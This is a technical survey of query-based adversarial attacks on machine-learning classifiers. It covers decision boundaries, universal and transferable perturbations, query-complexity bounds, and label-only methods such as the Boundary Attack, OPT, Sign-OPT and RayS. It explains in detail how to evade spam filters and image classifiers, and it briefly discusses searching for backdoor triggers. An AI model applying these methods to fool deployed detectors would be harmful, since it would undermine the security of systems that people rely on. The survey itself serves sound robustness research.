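# Query-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Classifiers: Locating Decision Boundaries and Building Universal and Transferable Perturbations

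## Classifiers, decision boundaries and attackers who can only send queries

A query-based attack finds inputs that a machine learning classifier gets wrong. The attacker sends the classifier inputs and reads its answers, without needing a copy of the model. Each query (one input and its answer) gives a little information about where the model's decisions change, and after enough queries an attacker can often find a small change to an input that causes an error. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of an image-recognition network that correctly labels a photograph as a tiger cat but labels it a bus after a slight change to the pixel values.

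Query-based attacks are part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them. Researchers have worked mostly on image classifiers, though they studied spam filters first and malware detectors face the same problem. Two questions are harder than how to alter a single image. One is whether the same small change also works on images the attacker never sent, and the other is whether it works on models the attacker never queried.

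### Regions and boundaries

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier takes a list of pixel values as its input. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is therefore a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The classifier assigns a class to every point in that space, most of which look like static. Points with the same class form regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where regions of different classes meet.

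Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, give the example of a classifier that takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂. It returns class 1 if x₁² + x₂² is at least 0.4 and class 0 otherwise. The decision boundary is therefore a circle around the origin with a radius of about 0.63, with class 0 inside and class 1 outside.

Models with many classes usually compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score, so the boundary lies wherever the top two scores tie. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) fixes an original input and defines S as the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the original class. S is positive where the decision has changed and zero on the boundary. In the disc example, with the original input at the centre, x₁² + x₂² − 0.4 serves as S.

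Nobody can draw the decision boundary of a trained image network, because its inputs have too many dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528. But an attacker usually needs only the part of the boundary close to a particular input.

### Perturbations and their size

A perturbation is a change added to an input, and a norm measures its size. In a grey image of four pixels, each with a value from 0 to 255, one perturbation might add 4 to a single pixel, while another might add 2 to two of the pixels and subtract 2 from the other two. The L2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, equals 4 in both cases. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value, so it equals 4 for the first perturbation and 2 for the second. Both norms are proxies for how noticeable a change is to a person, which neither measures directly.

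In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) limited perturbations to an L2 norm of 2,000 or an L-infinity norm of 10. The images themselves averaged roughly 50,000 and 250 on those norms, so each limit was about 4 percent of the average. They judged the altered images nearly indistinguishable from the originals.

Perturbation sizes from different papers may not be directly comparable. Some papers use pixel values from 0 to 255 and others rescale them to between 0 and 1, so an L-infinity limit of 10 in one paper is a limit of about 0.04 in another. The L2 norm also depends on how many pixels share the change. On the 0-to-1 scale, an L2 norm of 0.56 spread evenly over a 32 by 32 colour image changes each pixel value by just under 3 levels out of 255, compared with about 0.4 of a level for a 224 by 224 image.

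An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any class other than the original, while a targeted attack must make it return a specific class that the attacker chose beforehand. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen class is at least as large as the smallest that reaches any wrong class. With only two classes, as in the disc example, the two goals are the same.

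### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access sees everything, including the model's parameters, and can compute the gradient, the list of rates at which the model's output changes as each input value changes. The gradient gives the most damaging direction in which to change the input. With black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and the difficulty of the attack depends on what the outputs contain.

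Some services return score feedback, which consists of numbers such as class probabilities or logits, the raw scores from which a network computes probabilities. Suppose an attacker queries the disc classifier at the point (0.3, 0) and receives the score S = −0.31. A step of 0.1 directly outward gives −0.24, and a step of 0.1 sideways gives −0.30. From these three queries, the attacker can tell that outward is the better direction, although all three points lie well inside class 0. Score-based attacks on large networks estimate gradients from such differences.

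With hard-label feedback, the model returns only its decision, and attacks that need only this are called decision-based. The same three queries now all return class 0. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the shape of the attacker's objective. With only labels available, it is a step function that is flat almost everywhere, so a method that needs a slope has none to use.

Label-only access is best understood as the least an attacker can expect. An attack that succeeds with labels alone also succeeds when the service returns scores, and it still works against defences that flatten a model's gradients without moving its decision boundary. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) calls label-only access the most practical assumption, because most real applications return only the label, but the services that researchers have attacked fit that description only in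 part. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tested one service that returned only labels and another, Amazon's, that returned probabilities, which they discarded. Brendel and colleagues likewise ignored the confidence scores returned by Clarifai, an image-recognition company.

How much the attacker learns from a label depends on where the query lands. At the centre of the disc, a step of 0.1 in any direction returns class 0, which the attacker could have guessed, and shows only that the boundary is more than 0.1 away. At the point (0.6, 0), about 0.03 from the boundary, 42 percent of directions lead across it, so each label helps the attacker tell outward directions from inward ones. On the boundary itself, close to half of the directions lead outside the disc. A yes-or-no answer carries the most information, one bit, when both outcomes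 are equally likely.

This contrast is much sharper in high dimensions. A random direction in a space of *d* dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, including the one that leads to the boundary, so a random step of length δ typically changes the point's distance to the boundary by only about δ/√*d*. Chen and colleagues show that if the boundary is locally flat and lies at distance *D*, the share of random steps that cross it is at most (2/*c*)·exp(−*c*²/2), where *c* is roughly √*d*·*D*/δ. By this formula, for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, fewer than 3 random steps in 10,000 change the label even when the step is a hundred times longer than the distance to the boundary, so an attacker must get very close to the boundary to learn which way it faces.

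### One input, new inputs, other models

Saying that a perturbation works can mean three different things, and researchers use the terms for them inconsistently. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) explains "universal" as "transferability across different images (as opposed to models)", while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call success on other networks "cross-model universality". It is clearer to use *universal* for new inputs and *transfer* for other models.

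The most modest claim is that a perturbation changes the model's decision on one particular input. In a query attack, the attacker has already sent many variants of that input and can confirm the change from the model's output. Success alone proves little, since a large enough perturbation flips almost any label. Brendel and colleagues point out that even a search along a random straight line finds errors, but with perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of serious attacks. The evidence therefore has to cover the size of the perturbation and the number of queries, measured over many inputs. Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified test images from each of three small-image datasets and 100 from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with at most 25,000 queries per image.

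A universal perturbation is one fixed perturbation that changes the decision on a large share of inputs, including inputs not used to find it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues require that the norm of the perturbation *v* not exceed a set limit and that, for an input *x* drawn at random from the relevant population, the decision on *x* + *v* differ from the decision on *x* with at least a chosen probability. The fooling rate is the share of test inputs on which *v* changes the decision. It counts every changed decision, even when the model was wrong on the original image and is right on the perturbed one.

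Universality has to be tested on inputs that weren't used to build the perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the fooling rate on 50,000 others, and *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) uses the same design. Query-based attacks need a stricter condition, which is that the attacker must never have queried the test inputs, whether to build the perturbation, choose among candidates or decide when to stop.

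Transfer means that a perturbation found on one model also works on another. The first is often a surrogate model, which the attacker controls and uses in place of the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes a clean test of transfer, in which the attacker has full access to the surrogate and sends the target no queries while making the perturbation. Checking the finished perturbation still requires querying the target, but the attacker may not use the answers to revise the attack.

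A perturbation can be almost fully universal across images yet transfer much less well to other networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one for GoogLeNet, an image network, under the L-infinity limit of 10. It changed the decision on 80.8 percent of the images used to build it and 78.9 percent of the 50,000 new ones, but its fooling rate on five other networks was between 39.2 and 46.2 percent. This was a fairly easy test of transfer, because all five networks sorted the same kind of photographs into the same classes. These perturbations were also built with white-box access, so they show that such perturbations exist but not whether an attacker who can only send queries could find them.

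An attack that uses a surrogate trained on the target's own answers is hard to classify. The perturbation transfers from the surrogate to the target, but the attacker may have queried the target thousands of times to train the surrogate. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, describes transfer-based attacks as needing no interaction with the victim model, which excludes this kind. Success against the queried target is good evidence that the surrogate copied something useful, but it is no evidence about how the perturbation would do against a model the attacker never queried.

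### From spam filters to ImageNet

Evasion is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, while *Wild Patterns* (2017) dates the field to 2004 and the first attacks on linear spam filters. A linear filter adds up a weight for each word in a message and compares the total with a threshold. Its boundary is flat, and a spammer can cross it by adding enough words that the filter associates with legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues analysed such attacks in 2004. According to *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Lowd and Meek introduced a formal measure a year later of how hard it is to evade a given family of classifiers with an input close to the one the attacker wanted to use.

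In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues showed that neural networks were vulnerable too. Both groups followed gradients to find small perturbations that caused errors, which required white-box access. Papernot and colleagues showed how to attack a model without it. They drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad, used a model hosted by the company MetaMind to label them, and trained a surrogate on the labels. They then shifted each digit slightly in a direction to which the surrogate was sensitive, had the MetaMind model label the new points, and retrained the surrogate. Six rounds of doubling gave 6,400 labelled inputs. The surrogate was only 67 percent accurate, but the MetaMind model misclassified 78.72 percent of the digits perturbed using the surrogate's gradients. The figure rose to 84.24 percent when the starting set was 150 images from MNIST, the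 standard collection of handwritten digits.

Those perturbations changed pixel values by 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, more than seven times the limit that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used on photographs. Papernot and colleagues report that people could still read the digits, however. Vassilev and colleagues describe the surrogate's training queries as score-based, but the original paper states that the attack used only labels.

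Brendel and colleagues doubted that the method would carry over from digits to varied natural images, and in 2017 they wrote that no effective label-only attack yet scaled to ImageNet. Their Boundary Attack, the first to do so, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. It needs no surrogate model or training data. On three ImageNet networks, it found untargeted perturbations about as small as those of the best gradient-based attacks of the time, but it needed far more queries.

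Much of the work since then has gone into reducing the number of queries an attack needs, and current estimates of that number differ. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent black-box techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) says that decision-based attacks often need up to tens of thousands, most of them very similar to one another. Both can be true, because the number depends on what the model returns, whether the attacker wants a particular class, and above all how small the perturbation has to be.

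## Theory: how many answers it takes to locate a boundary

Suppose an attacker has two inputs that a classifier puts in different classes. The decision must change somewhere on the segment between them, and binary search finds a place where it does. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different classes, and repeats. In a search from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the disc classifier, whose boundary lies at a radius of about 0.63, returns class 0 at 0.5, class 1 at 0.75, class 0 at 0.625 and class 1 at 0.6875. After these four queries, the attacker knows that the decision changes between 0.625 and 0.6875. After ten, the interval has shrunk to 1/1,024 of the segment.

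No method guarantees the same precision as binary search with fewer labels. But binary search finds only one crossing, which may not be the closest to the original input if the segment crosses the boundary several times.

Finding which way a boundary faces takes more than one boundary point. If the boundary is a straight line in the plane, two points determine it. In *d* dimensions, *d* points determine a hyperplane, the flat counterpart of a line, if they are in general position, meaning that none is redundant. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, *d* is 150,528, so at ten queries per point an attacker would need about 1.5 million queries, 60 times the limit that Chen and colleagues set for each image.

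Even that figure holds only if the boundary is flat and small errors in the points don't matter. An ellipsoid centred on the origin, one of the simplest curved surfaces, has about *d*²/2 unknown numbers, or more than 11 billion for the same image. Researchers have recovered some small neural networks completely from queries, but an attacker who only wants to cause errors needs just one nearby point on the other side of the boundary.

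### Linear and convex classifiers

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries a spammer needs to find such a point. Their spammer has an ideal message that the filter blocks and a legitimate message that it lets through. A message's distance from the ideal one is a weighted sum of the sizes of the changes. The spammer wants a message that passes the filter and whose distance is within a fixed factor of the smallest that would pass. The attack counts as efficient if the number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features.

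Some filters can't be searched efficiently. If a filter passes only two of all possible messages and the spammer knows one of them, finding the other takes a lucky guess or an exhaustive search. With 30 features that are each present or absent, there are about a billion possible messages.

Linear filters are much easier. If the features can take any numerical value, the spammer first turns a blocked message into a legitimate one, one feature at a time, until the label changes. This takes at most one query per feature and gives two messages on opposite sides of the boundary that differ in a single feature. A binary search on that feature then finds a point very close to the boundary. From there, the spammer moves along every other feature in turn and measures the distance to the boundary. If crossing it takes 2 units of one feature and 6 of another, the first has three times the weight of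 the second. The disguise with the lowest cost puts the entire change into the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, because a change of equal cost to any other feature moves the message less far toward the boundary. Lowd and Meek proved that this method can get arbitrarily close to the minimum cost with polynomially many queries.

Real spam filters often record only whether a word is present, so an attacker has no continuous range of values to search. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. However, they found an efficient attack that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from a legitimate message and treats it as the spammer's ideal message plus a long list of changes. The spammer removes any unnecessary change and replaces two changes with one whenever the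 message still passes the filter, until neither step is possible.

They tested the attack on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. For each combination of filter and word list, the median disguise took 10 to 17 percent more changes than the optimum, and none exceeded the optimum by more than 50 percent. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000, with a list of 1,000 random words, to 261,000, with a dictionary of 23,000 words. The longest run took almost 6.5 million queries. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the label, which made up 16.3 percent of runs on one filter and 27.6 percent on the other.

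The attack on numerical features recovers the whole boundary, at least approximately. Nelson and colleagues showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that evasion doesn't require recovering the boundary. They studied classifiers in which one of the two regions is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, as a disc does but a ring does not. Recovering a general convex region takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, but finding a point outside it that is close to the attacker's desired input can take far fewer.

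Suppose the blocked region is convex and the attacker measures the total change to an input by adding up the sizes of the changes to its features. The inputs within a total change of *C* from the attacker's ideal input form a diamond around it. With *D* features the diamond has 2*D* corners, each of which changes just one feature. If the filter blocks every corner, convexity implies that it blocks the whole diamond, so the attacker needs a total change larger than *C*. If a corner passes, a total change of *C* is enough. The attacker can therefore use binary search on *C* to approximate the smallest change that passes. For example, if there are 784 features and the attacker knows the minimum to within a factor of 1,024, getting within 1 percent of it takes at most ten rounds, or 15,680 queries. A better ordering of the queries reduces the total to the order of *L* + √*L*·*D*, where *L* is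 the number of rounds. No algorithm can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of *D* and *L*, so there is little room for improvement.

The result is very different if the attacker measures the size of a perturbation by the L2 norm, as most research on images does. To guarantee a perturbation within a factor of two of the smallest, any algorithm needs at least (4/3)^((*D*−2)/2) queries in the worst case, which is more than 10⁴⁸ for 784 features. Because the L2 ball is round, a flat boundary can cut off a thin cap between the points the attacker has queried, and the number of possible caps grows exponentially with the dimension. Querying only the 2*D* single-feature directions guarantees a result within a factor of about √*D*, or 28 in this example.

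If the region that passes the filter is the convex one, Nelson and colleagues give a randomised algorithm that works for both cost measures. It needs on the order of *D*⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is polynomial but comes to about 3 × 10¹⁴ for 784 features.

These are worst-case guarantees over a family of classifiers. The regions of an image network don't have to be convex, and practical attacks aren't guaranteed to find perturbations close to the smallest possible. The figure of 10⁴⁸ therefore doesn't rule out successful L2 attacks on images, but it does mean that an attacker or auditor can rarely be sure that no smaller perturbation exists.

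In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) studied the auditor's problem. A user who knows the correct label can check with a single query whether a model gets an input wrong. Ruling out errors at every nearby point is harder, and for some simple classes of model no finite number of queries is enough. Suppose the boundary is a straight line in the plane and the user wants to check every point in a disc. However many points the user queries, the line could still cut off a sliver of the disc that contains none of them. If the neighbourhood is a diamond instead, the labels of its four corners are enough to show whether the line cuts through it. Ashtiani and colleagues call such a set of points a witness set.

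They also found a link between attack and defence. If a perfect attacker, who finds a harmful perturbation whenever there is one, needs only polynomially many queries, then a learner can obtain a robust classifier from a modest amount of data. This holds for certain classes of model, roughly those in which a few training examples are enough to reconstruct the trained classifier.

### Half the damage of a white-box attacker

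Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, dropped the requirement that the attacker be perfect and measured success over a whole population of inputs. A learning algorithm trains a two-class classifier on *m* random examples. The benchmark is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong when a white-box attacker gives each input its own worst perturbation of L2 norm at most ε. This share depends on how much of the data lies close to the boundary. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, give bounds on this amount but do not count queries.

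The black-box attacker sends *q* queries, choosing each one based on earlier answers if it wishes, and must then output a rule that assigns a perturbation of norm at most ε to every input. The query complexity is the smallest *q* that lets some attacker cause at least half as many errors as a white-box attacker could, with probability at least 0.99 over the random choice of training examples. For example, if the worst perturbations would cause errors on 40 percent of inputs, the rule must cause errors on at least 20 percent.

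This attacker knows the distribution of the inputs, their correct labels and the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computation. The attacker lacks only the training examples and any random numbers used in training. An attacker who had those too could retrain the classifier and would need no queries.

The main theorem of Głuch and Urbanke gives a lower bound on the number of queries. Consider all the classifiers that training could have produced, weighted by their probability, and let *P* be the largest share of them on which any single rule succeeds. An attacker who succeeds with probability 1 − κ needs at least

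log₂((1 − κ) / *P*)

queries. The proof treats the attacker's strategy as a tree. Each branching point holds a query, and the attacker goes left or right depending on the answer. Each endpoint holds the rule that the attacker outputs after that sequence of answers. With *q* two-way answers there are at most 2^*q* endpoints, and the rule at each endpoint works on at most a share *P* of the classifiers. All the rules together therefore cover at most a share 2^*q*·*P*, which has to be at least 1 − κ. Głuch and Urbanke phrase the argument in terms of entropy, but this count gives the same bound.

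Suppose that no single rule works on more than one in 2²⁰ (about one in a million) of the possible classifiers. An attacker with 10 queries can choose among at most 1,024 rules, which together work on at most 0.1 percent of the classifiers. To succeed with probability 0.99, the attacker needs at least 20 queries, since the formula gives 19.99.

The bound depends heavily on what the model returns. If the label can be any of 1,000 classes, every branching point may have 1,000 branches, and the same counting argument gives a bound of only 3 queries. If the model returns scores, the bound can be even lower. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) proves more generally that the minimum number of queries is inversely proportional to the information each reply carries about what the attacker wants to know.

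### Why some classifiers take more queries than others

By this theorem, a classifier is hard to attack if its boundary is hard to predict from the learning algorithm and the data distribution alone. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give every input the class of the closest training example, are a good example. Głuch and Urbanke place the training examples at random on two parallel segments in the plane, *z* apart, with one segment for each class. The boundary runs roughly midway between the segments but bulges towards a segment wherever that segment has a gap between training examples. With perturbations of at most *z*/10, an attacker can exploit only gaps of about 1.8*z* or longer.

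Finding one such gap gives the attacker almost no information about where the next one is. Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to the number of training examples for an attacker who wants a fraction 1 − λ of the white-box damage, where λ depends on *z* and may be small. The proof does not cover the attacker in the main definition, who wants half of that damage. They conjecture that nearest-neighbour classifiers behave similarly in higher dimensions.

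A linear classifier trained on the same two segments has a line as its boundary, and two binary searches recover it approximately, whatever the size of the training set. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the learning algorithm.

Quadratic networks, which have one hidden layer whose units square their inputs, probably fall in between. Głuch and Urbanke analyse them on a task from Gilmer and colleagues, in which one class lies on a sphere of radius 1 in *d* dimensions and the other on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. The network's boundary is an ellipsoid. When Gilmer and colleagues trained such a network in 500 dimensions, its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, yet perturbations of about 0.18 could cause errors on half of the inputs.

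An ellipsoid has on the order of *d*² parameters, so Głuch and Urbanke expect about that many queries to be enough, although they do not construct the attack. They prove a lower bound of order *d* only for a simplified model, in which all the errors lie in one randomly placed cap that covers 1 percent of one of the spheres. They conjecture that a real quadratic network is at least as hard to attack as this model. As with nearest neighbours, the proof applies to an attacker who wants a fraction 1 − λ of the white-box damage.

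One attack on the cap uses on the order of *d* queries. The attacker queries random points on both spheres, averages the misclassified ones, and pushes every input in the direction of that average. A push of only about 2.3/√*d*, or roughly 0.1 in 500 dimensions, can move half of the inner sphere into a cap that covers 1 percent of it. This attack does half as much damage as the white-box attack, so it does not strictly match the lower bound, which applies to an attacker who aims to do more damage.

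Accuracy also makes a classifier harder to attack, but the benefit grows slowly. Let δ be the classifier's ordinary error rate and η the white-box damage. Suppose also that no input near the data is especially error-prone, meaning that at most a share *C*·δ of the possible classifiers misclassify any such input, for some constant *C*. Głuch and Urbanke show that the attacker then needs at least log₂(η/(3*C*δ)) queries. With η = 0.5 and *C* = 1, the attacker needs at least 18 queries if the error rate is one in a million, and at least 64 if it is 10⁻²⁰.

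A defender can make the boundary less predictable by adding randomness. Głuch and Urbanke restate their earlier result as a defence that can be added to any accurate two-class classifier. It combines random noise with a random division of the input space and at most doubles the error rate. If the classes are at least a distance ε apart, an attacker limited to perturbations of size ε′ needs at least on the order of ε/(√*d*·ε′) queries. This guarantee is weak for images. In 150,528 dimensions, √*d* is about 388, so ignoring constants, the bound guarantees protection against 100 queries only for perturbations smaller than about 1/39,000 of the distance between the classes.

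Still, this limit applies to every possible attack. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) instead shows that its defence raises an upper bound on the number of steps needed by attacks that estimate gradients from scores. Those attacks may need fewer steps than the bound, and the analysis does not cover other kinds of attack.

### Rules and universal perturbations

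In this theory, the attacker must commit to a rule for perturbing inputs after the queries end. The rule has to work on inputs drawn from the whole distribution, nearly all of which the attacker never queried. Głuch and Urbanke modelled this on the surrogate attack by Papernot and colleagues, in which the attacker queries the target first and perturbs inputs afterwards. Their definition therefore covers one requirement of universality, success on new inputs.

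A rule only partly captures the idea of a universal perturbation, because it may push every input in a different direction, while a universal perturbation is the same for all of them. Every universal perturbation is also a rule, so a lower bound on the queries needed to find a good rule applies to universal perturbations that do the same damage. A lower bound for universal perturbations need not apply to rules, because an attacker may be able to find an excellent rule in a few queries for a classifier on which no single vector does half of the white-box damage.

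The attack on the spherical cap is nearly universal. It pushes all inputs towards the same point, and in high dimensions this moves most of them by nearly the same vector. But this happens because all the errors in this model lie in one region. Whether the errors of trained image networks are also concentrated this way depends on the shape of their boundaries, which has to be measured.

### How far the bounds apply to real attacks

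All these proofs concern simple shapes, such as segments, spheres and convex regions. Głuch and Urbanke do not prove a bound for any network trained on photographs, and calculating *P* for one would require knowing how its boundary varies between training runs.

Assuming that the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution makes a lower bound stronger, because a real attacker with the same goal can't do better. But many real attackers have an easier goal, and these bounds do not apply to them. Someone who wants a single image misclassified, for example, does not need a rule for the whole distribution.

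A lower bound also does not show that an attack exists. If the theorem gives 20, then 19 queries are too few, but 20 million may be too few as well. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) shows how large the gap between a bound and the number of queries needed can be in a related problem. It studies backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model to force a particular label, and asks how many label-only queries it takes to find any trigger that works often enough. The paper constructs two families of *H* possible models each. Every trigger has the same success rate in both families, and if the model is chosen at random, every possible answer to any single query also has the same probability in both. Yet the best strategy needs on the order of log *H* queries for one family and on the order of *H* for the other. Ignoring constant factors, with a million possible models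 that is about 20 queries for the first family and a million for the second.

The gap arises because the same answers rule out different sets of models in the two families. The first query is equally informative in both, but later queries eliminate the remaining candidates at very different rates. Hwang and Seok confirmed the predicted query counts with image classifiers they trained for the purpose. A bound like Głuch and Urbanke's, which depends only on how often each rule succeeds, would be the same for both families and at most on the order of log *H*, so it can be exponentially lower than the true number of queries.

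Other recent theory examines the conditions that would make a practical attack efficient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) assumes that a model's gradient is made up of blocks of values with the same sign, so an attacker can look for the sign of a whole block instead of testing every pixel value separately. The attack uses patterns in its starting direction to decide which groups of values to test, and each test takes a small, fixed number of queries. On ImageNet images whose true gradients had more than 50,000 blocks, there were about 20,000 groups to test at a block size of 4 and about 6,000 at a block size of 16. The bound on the number of queries depends on the block assumption, so the bound may not hold for a classifier whose gradient changes sign from one value to the next.

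## How labels alone reveal the distance and direction of a boundary

An attacker who sees only labels usually begins with two images, the original and another that the classifier puts in a different class. For an untargeted attack, the other image can be random noise. Binary search between them finds a point on the decision boundary, but that point usually looks like a blend of the two. The attacker needs a boundary point so close to the original that a person would not notice the difference. Methods for finding one fall into three kinds: walking along the boundary at random, comparing the distance to the boundary in different directions, and estimating which way the boundary faces.

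### Walking along the boundary

In Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack, the attacker draws random pixels until the classifier gives them a different label from the original image. A targeted attack starts from an image of the chosen class instead. The attacker then takes a sideways step, adding a small random change and rescaling the result to keep the same distance from the original. If a query shows that the label is still wrong, the attacker takes a short step straight towards the original and queries again. If either step brings back the original label, the attacker undoes it and draws another. The current image therefore always has a wrong label, and its distance from the original never grows.

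The attacker adjusts both step sizes to the shape of the boundary. Where the boundary is flat, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are long enough for the boundary to curve noticeably, and the attacker shortens them. If the share is close to half or higher, the attacker lengthens them. The attacker also shortens the inward step when too many attempts fail and lengthens it when most succeed. The inward step usually has to shrink as the image approaches the original, and the attack has converged when this step size reaches zero.

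The walk is slow because a random step in high dimensions is almost perpendicular to any useful direction. Let α be the angle between the boundary's normal (the direction perpendicular to it) and the line from the original image to the current one. On a flat boundary in *d* dimensions, a typical favourable sideways step of δ times the current distance allows an inward step of about δ·tan α/√*d* − δ²/2 times that distance. The subtracted term accounts for keeping the distance from the original image constant during the sideways step.

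With the best choice of δ, the inward step covers a fraction tan²α/(2*d*) of the distance to the original. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is about 3 percent when the current image is 100 times as far from the original as the nearest boundary point, and about one part in 300,000 when α has fallen to 45 degrees. Brendel and colleagues saw a similar slowdown. Their perturbations became almost imperceptible early on, but full convergence on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, took an average of 1.2 million queries.

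### Comparing distances along rays

Cheng and colleagues' OPT attack looks for a nearby boundary point by searching over directions from the original image *x*₀. For each direction θ, *g*(θ) is the distance from *x*₀ to the first point in that direction where the label is wrong. The closest boundary point lies in the direction that minimizes *g*.

The disc classifier shows why this helps. Near (0.3, 0) every label is class 0, but the distance to the boundary depends on the direction: 0.33 straight outward, 0.38 at 45 degrees to that, 0.56 sideways and 0.93 through the centre. A small change in direction changes the distance only slightly, so *g* is continuous even though the label is a step function. Cheng and colleagues describe *g* as usually continuous. If a ray just misses a bulge in the boundary, for example, *g* jumps to the distance at which the ray next meets the boundary.

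To measure *g* for a new direction, the attacker queries equally spaced points along the ray until the label changes, then uses binary search within the last interval. Later measurements take fewer queries because the direction has changed only a little, so the attacker can start from the previous distance and move in or out by 1 percent at a time until the label changes.

OPT estimates the slope of *g* by turning θ slightly in a random direction, measuring *g* again and dividing the change in *g* by the size of the turn. It averages 20 such estimates, turns θ in the direction that reduces *g*, and repeats. Each of the 20 measurements needs its own binary search, so a single update can take hundreds of queries.

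Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Sign-OPT* that the attacker often needs to know only whether a new direction is better, which takes one query. The attacker queries the point at the old distance *g*(θ) along the new direction. If the label is wrong, that point is already past the boundary, so the new direction's distance is smaller. If the label is unchanged, the attacker treats the new direction as worse.

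In the disc example, the sideways ray from (0.3, 0) meets the boundary at a distance of 0.557. Turning the ray slightly outward and going the same distance leads to (0.355, 0.554), which is in class 1, so the boundary is closer in this direction. Turning it slightly towards the centre leads to (0.245, 0.554), which is in class 0. A wrong label proves that the boundary is no farther away in the new direction than in the old one. The original label suggests that it is farther away but doesn't prove it, because the ray could have left the original class and come back before the queried point.

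Sign-OPT tests many random turns, typically 200, and gives each a weight of +1 if it increases the distance and −1 if it decreases it. The weighted sum of the turns estimates the direction in which *g* increases, so the attacker turns θ the opposite way. A variant looks for the shortest vector that agrees with all the signs, using the method that trains a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. In tests, the variant needed about as many queries as the weighted sum.

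Sign-OPT has a fairly weak convergence guarantee. After *T* updates with *Q* turns each, the bound on the average slope of *g* is of order √*d*/√*T* + *d*/√*Q*. More updates reduce only the first term, so the bound approaches zero only if each update also uses more queries.

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack called ARS-OPT. It uses the same one-query test, but estimates the slope at the direction where it predicts the search is heading instead of at the current one. It bases this prediction on momentum, a running record of earlier updates. Under standard assumptions, the gap between the distance found after *T* iterations and the smallest possible distance shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*². The individual slope estimates are no more accurate than those of Sign-OPT, so the improvement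 comes from how the attack uses them.

### Searching among patterns of signs

If the L-infinity norm measures the perturbation, the attacker can restrict the search to a finite set of directions. Under this norm, changing every pixel value by the full amount allowed produces a perturbation no larger than changing one value by that amount. The attacker therefore only has to choose whether to raise or lower each of the *d* pixel values, which gives 2^*d* sign patterns. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches these patterns without estimating slopes.

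RayS starts with a pattern that raises every pixel value. It then reverses the signs in one block of the image at a time, starting with large blocks and moving to smaller ones. It tests each new pattern with a single query at the shortest distance found so far. If the label is wrong there, RayS runs a binary search for the pattern's exact distance to the boundary. Otherwise, it drops the pattern.

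Suppose an image has four pixels and the label changes when 4*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 3*x*₃ + 2*x*₄ reaches 12, where each *x* is the change to one pixel. If all four pixels are raised equally, the label changes when each has risen by 6. Reversing the sign of the last two changes together reduces the required size to 3, and then reversing the second reduces it to 2. Reversing the last one again gives 1.2, the smallest possible value. The last pixel's sign had to be reversed twice because the first reversal grouped it with the third pixel, which needed the opposite sign. On real images, reversing large blocks of pixels together works fairly well because neighbouring pixels tend to need the same sign.

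Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, the version that tests one value at a time reaches a pattern that no single reversal can improve. On a flat boundary this is the best pattern, but on a curved one, reversing two values together might still improve it. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* connects this search to white-box attacks by showing that sign-flipping methods approximate the sign of the model's gradient at each pixel value.

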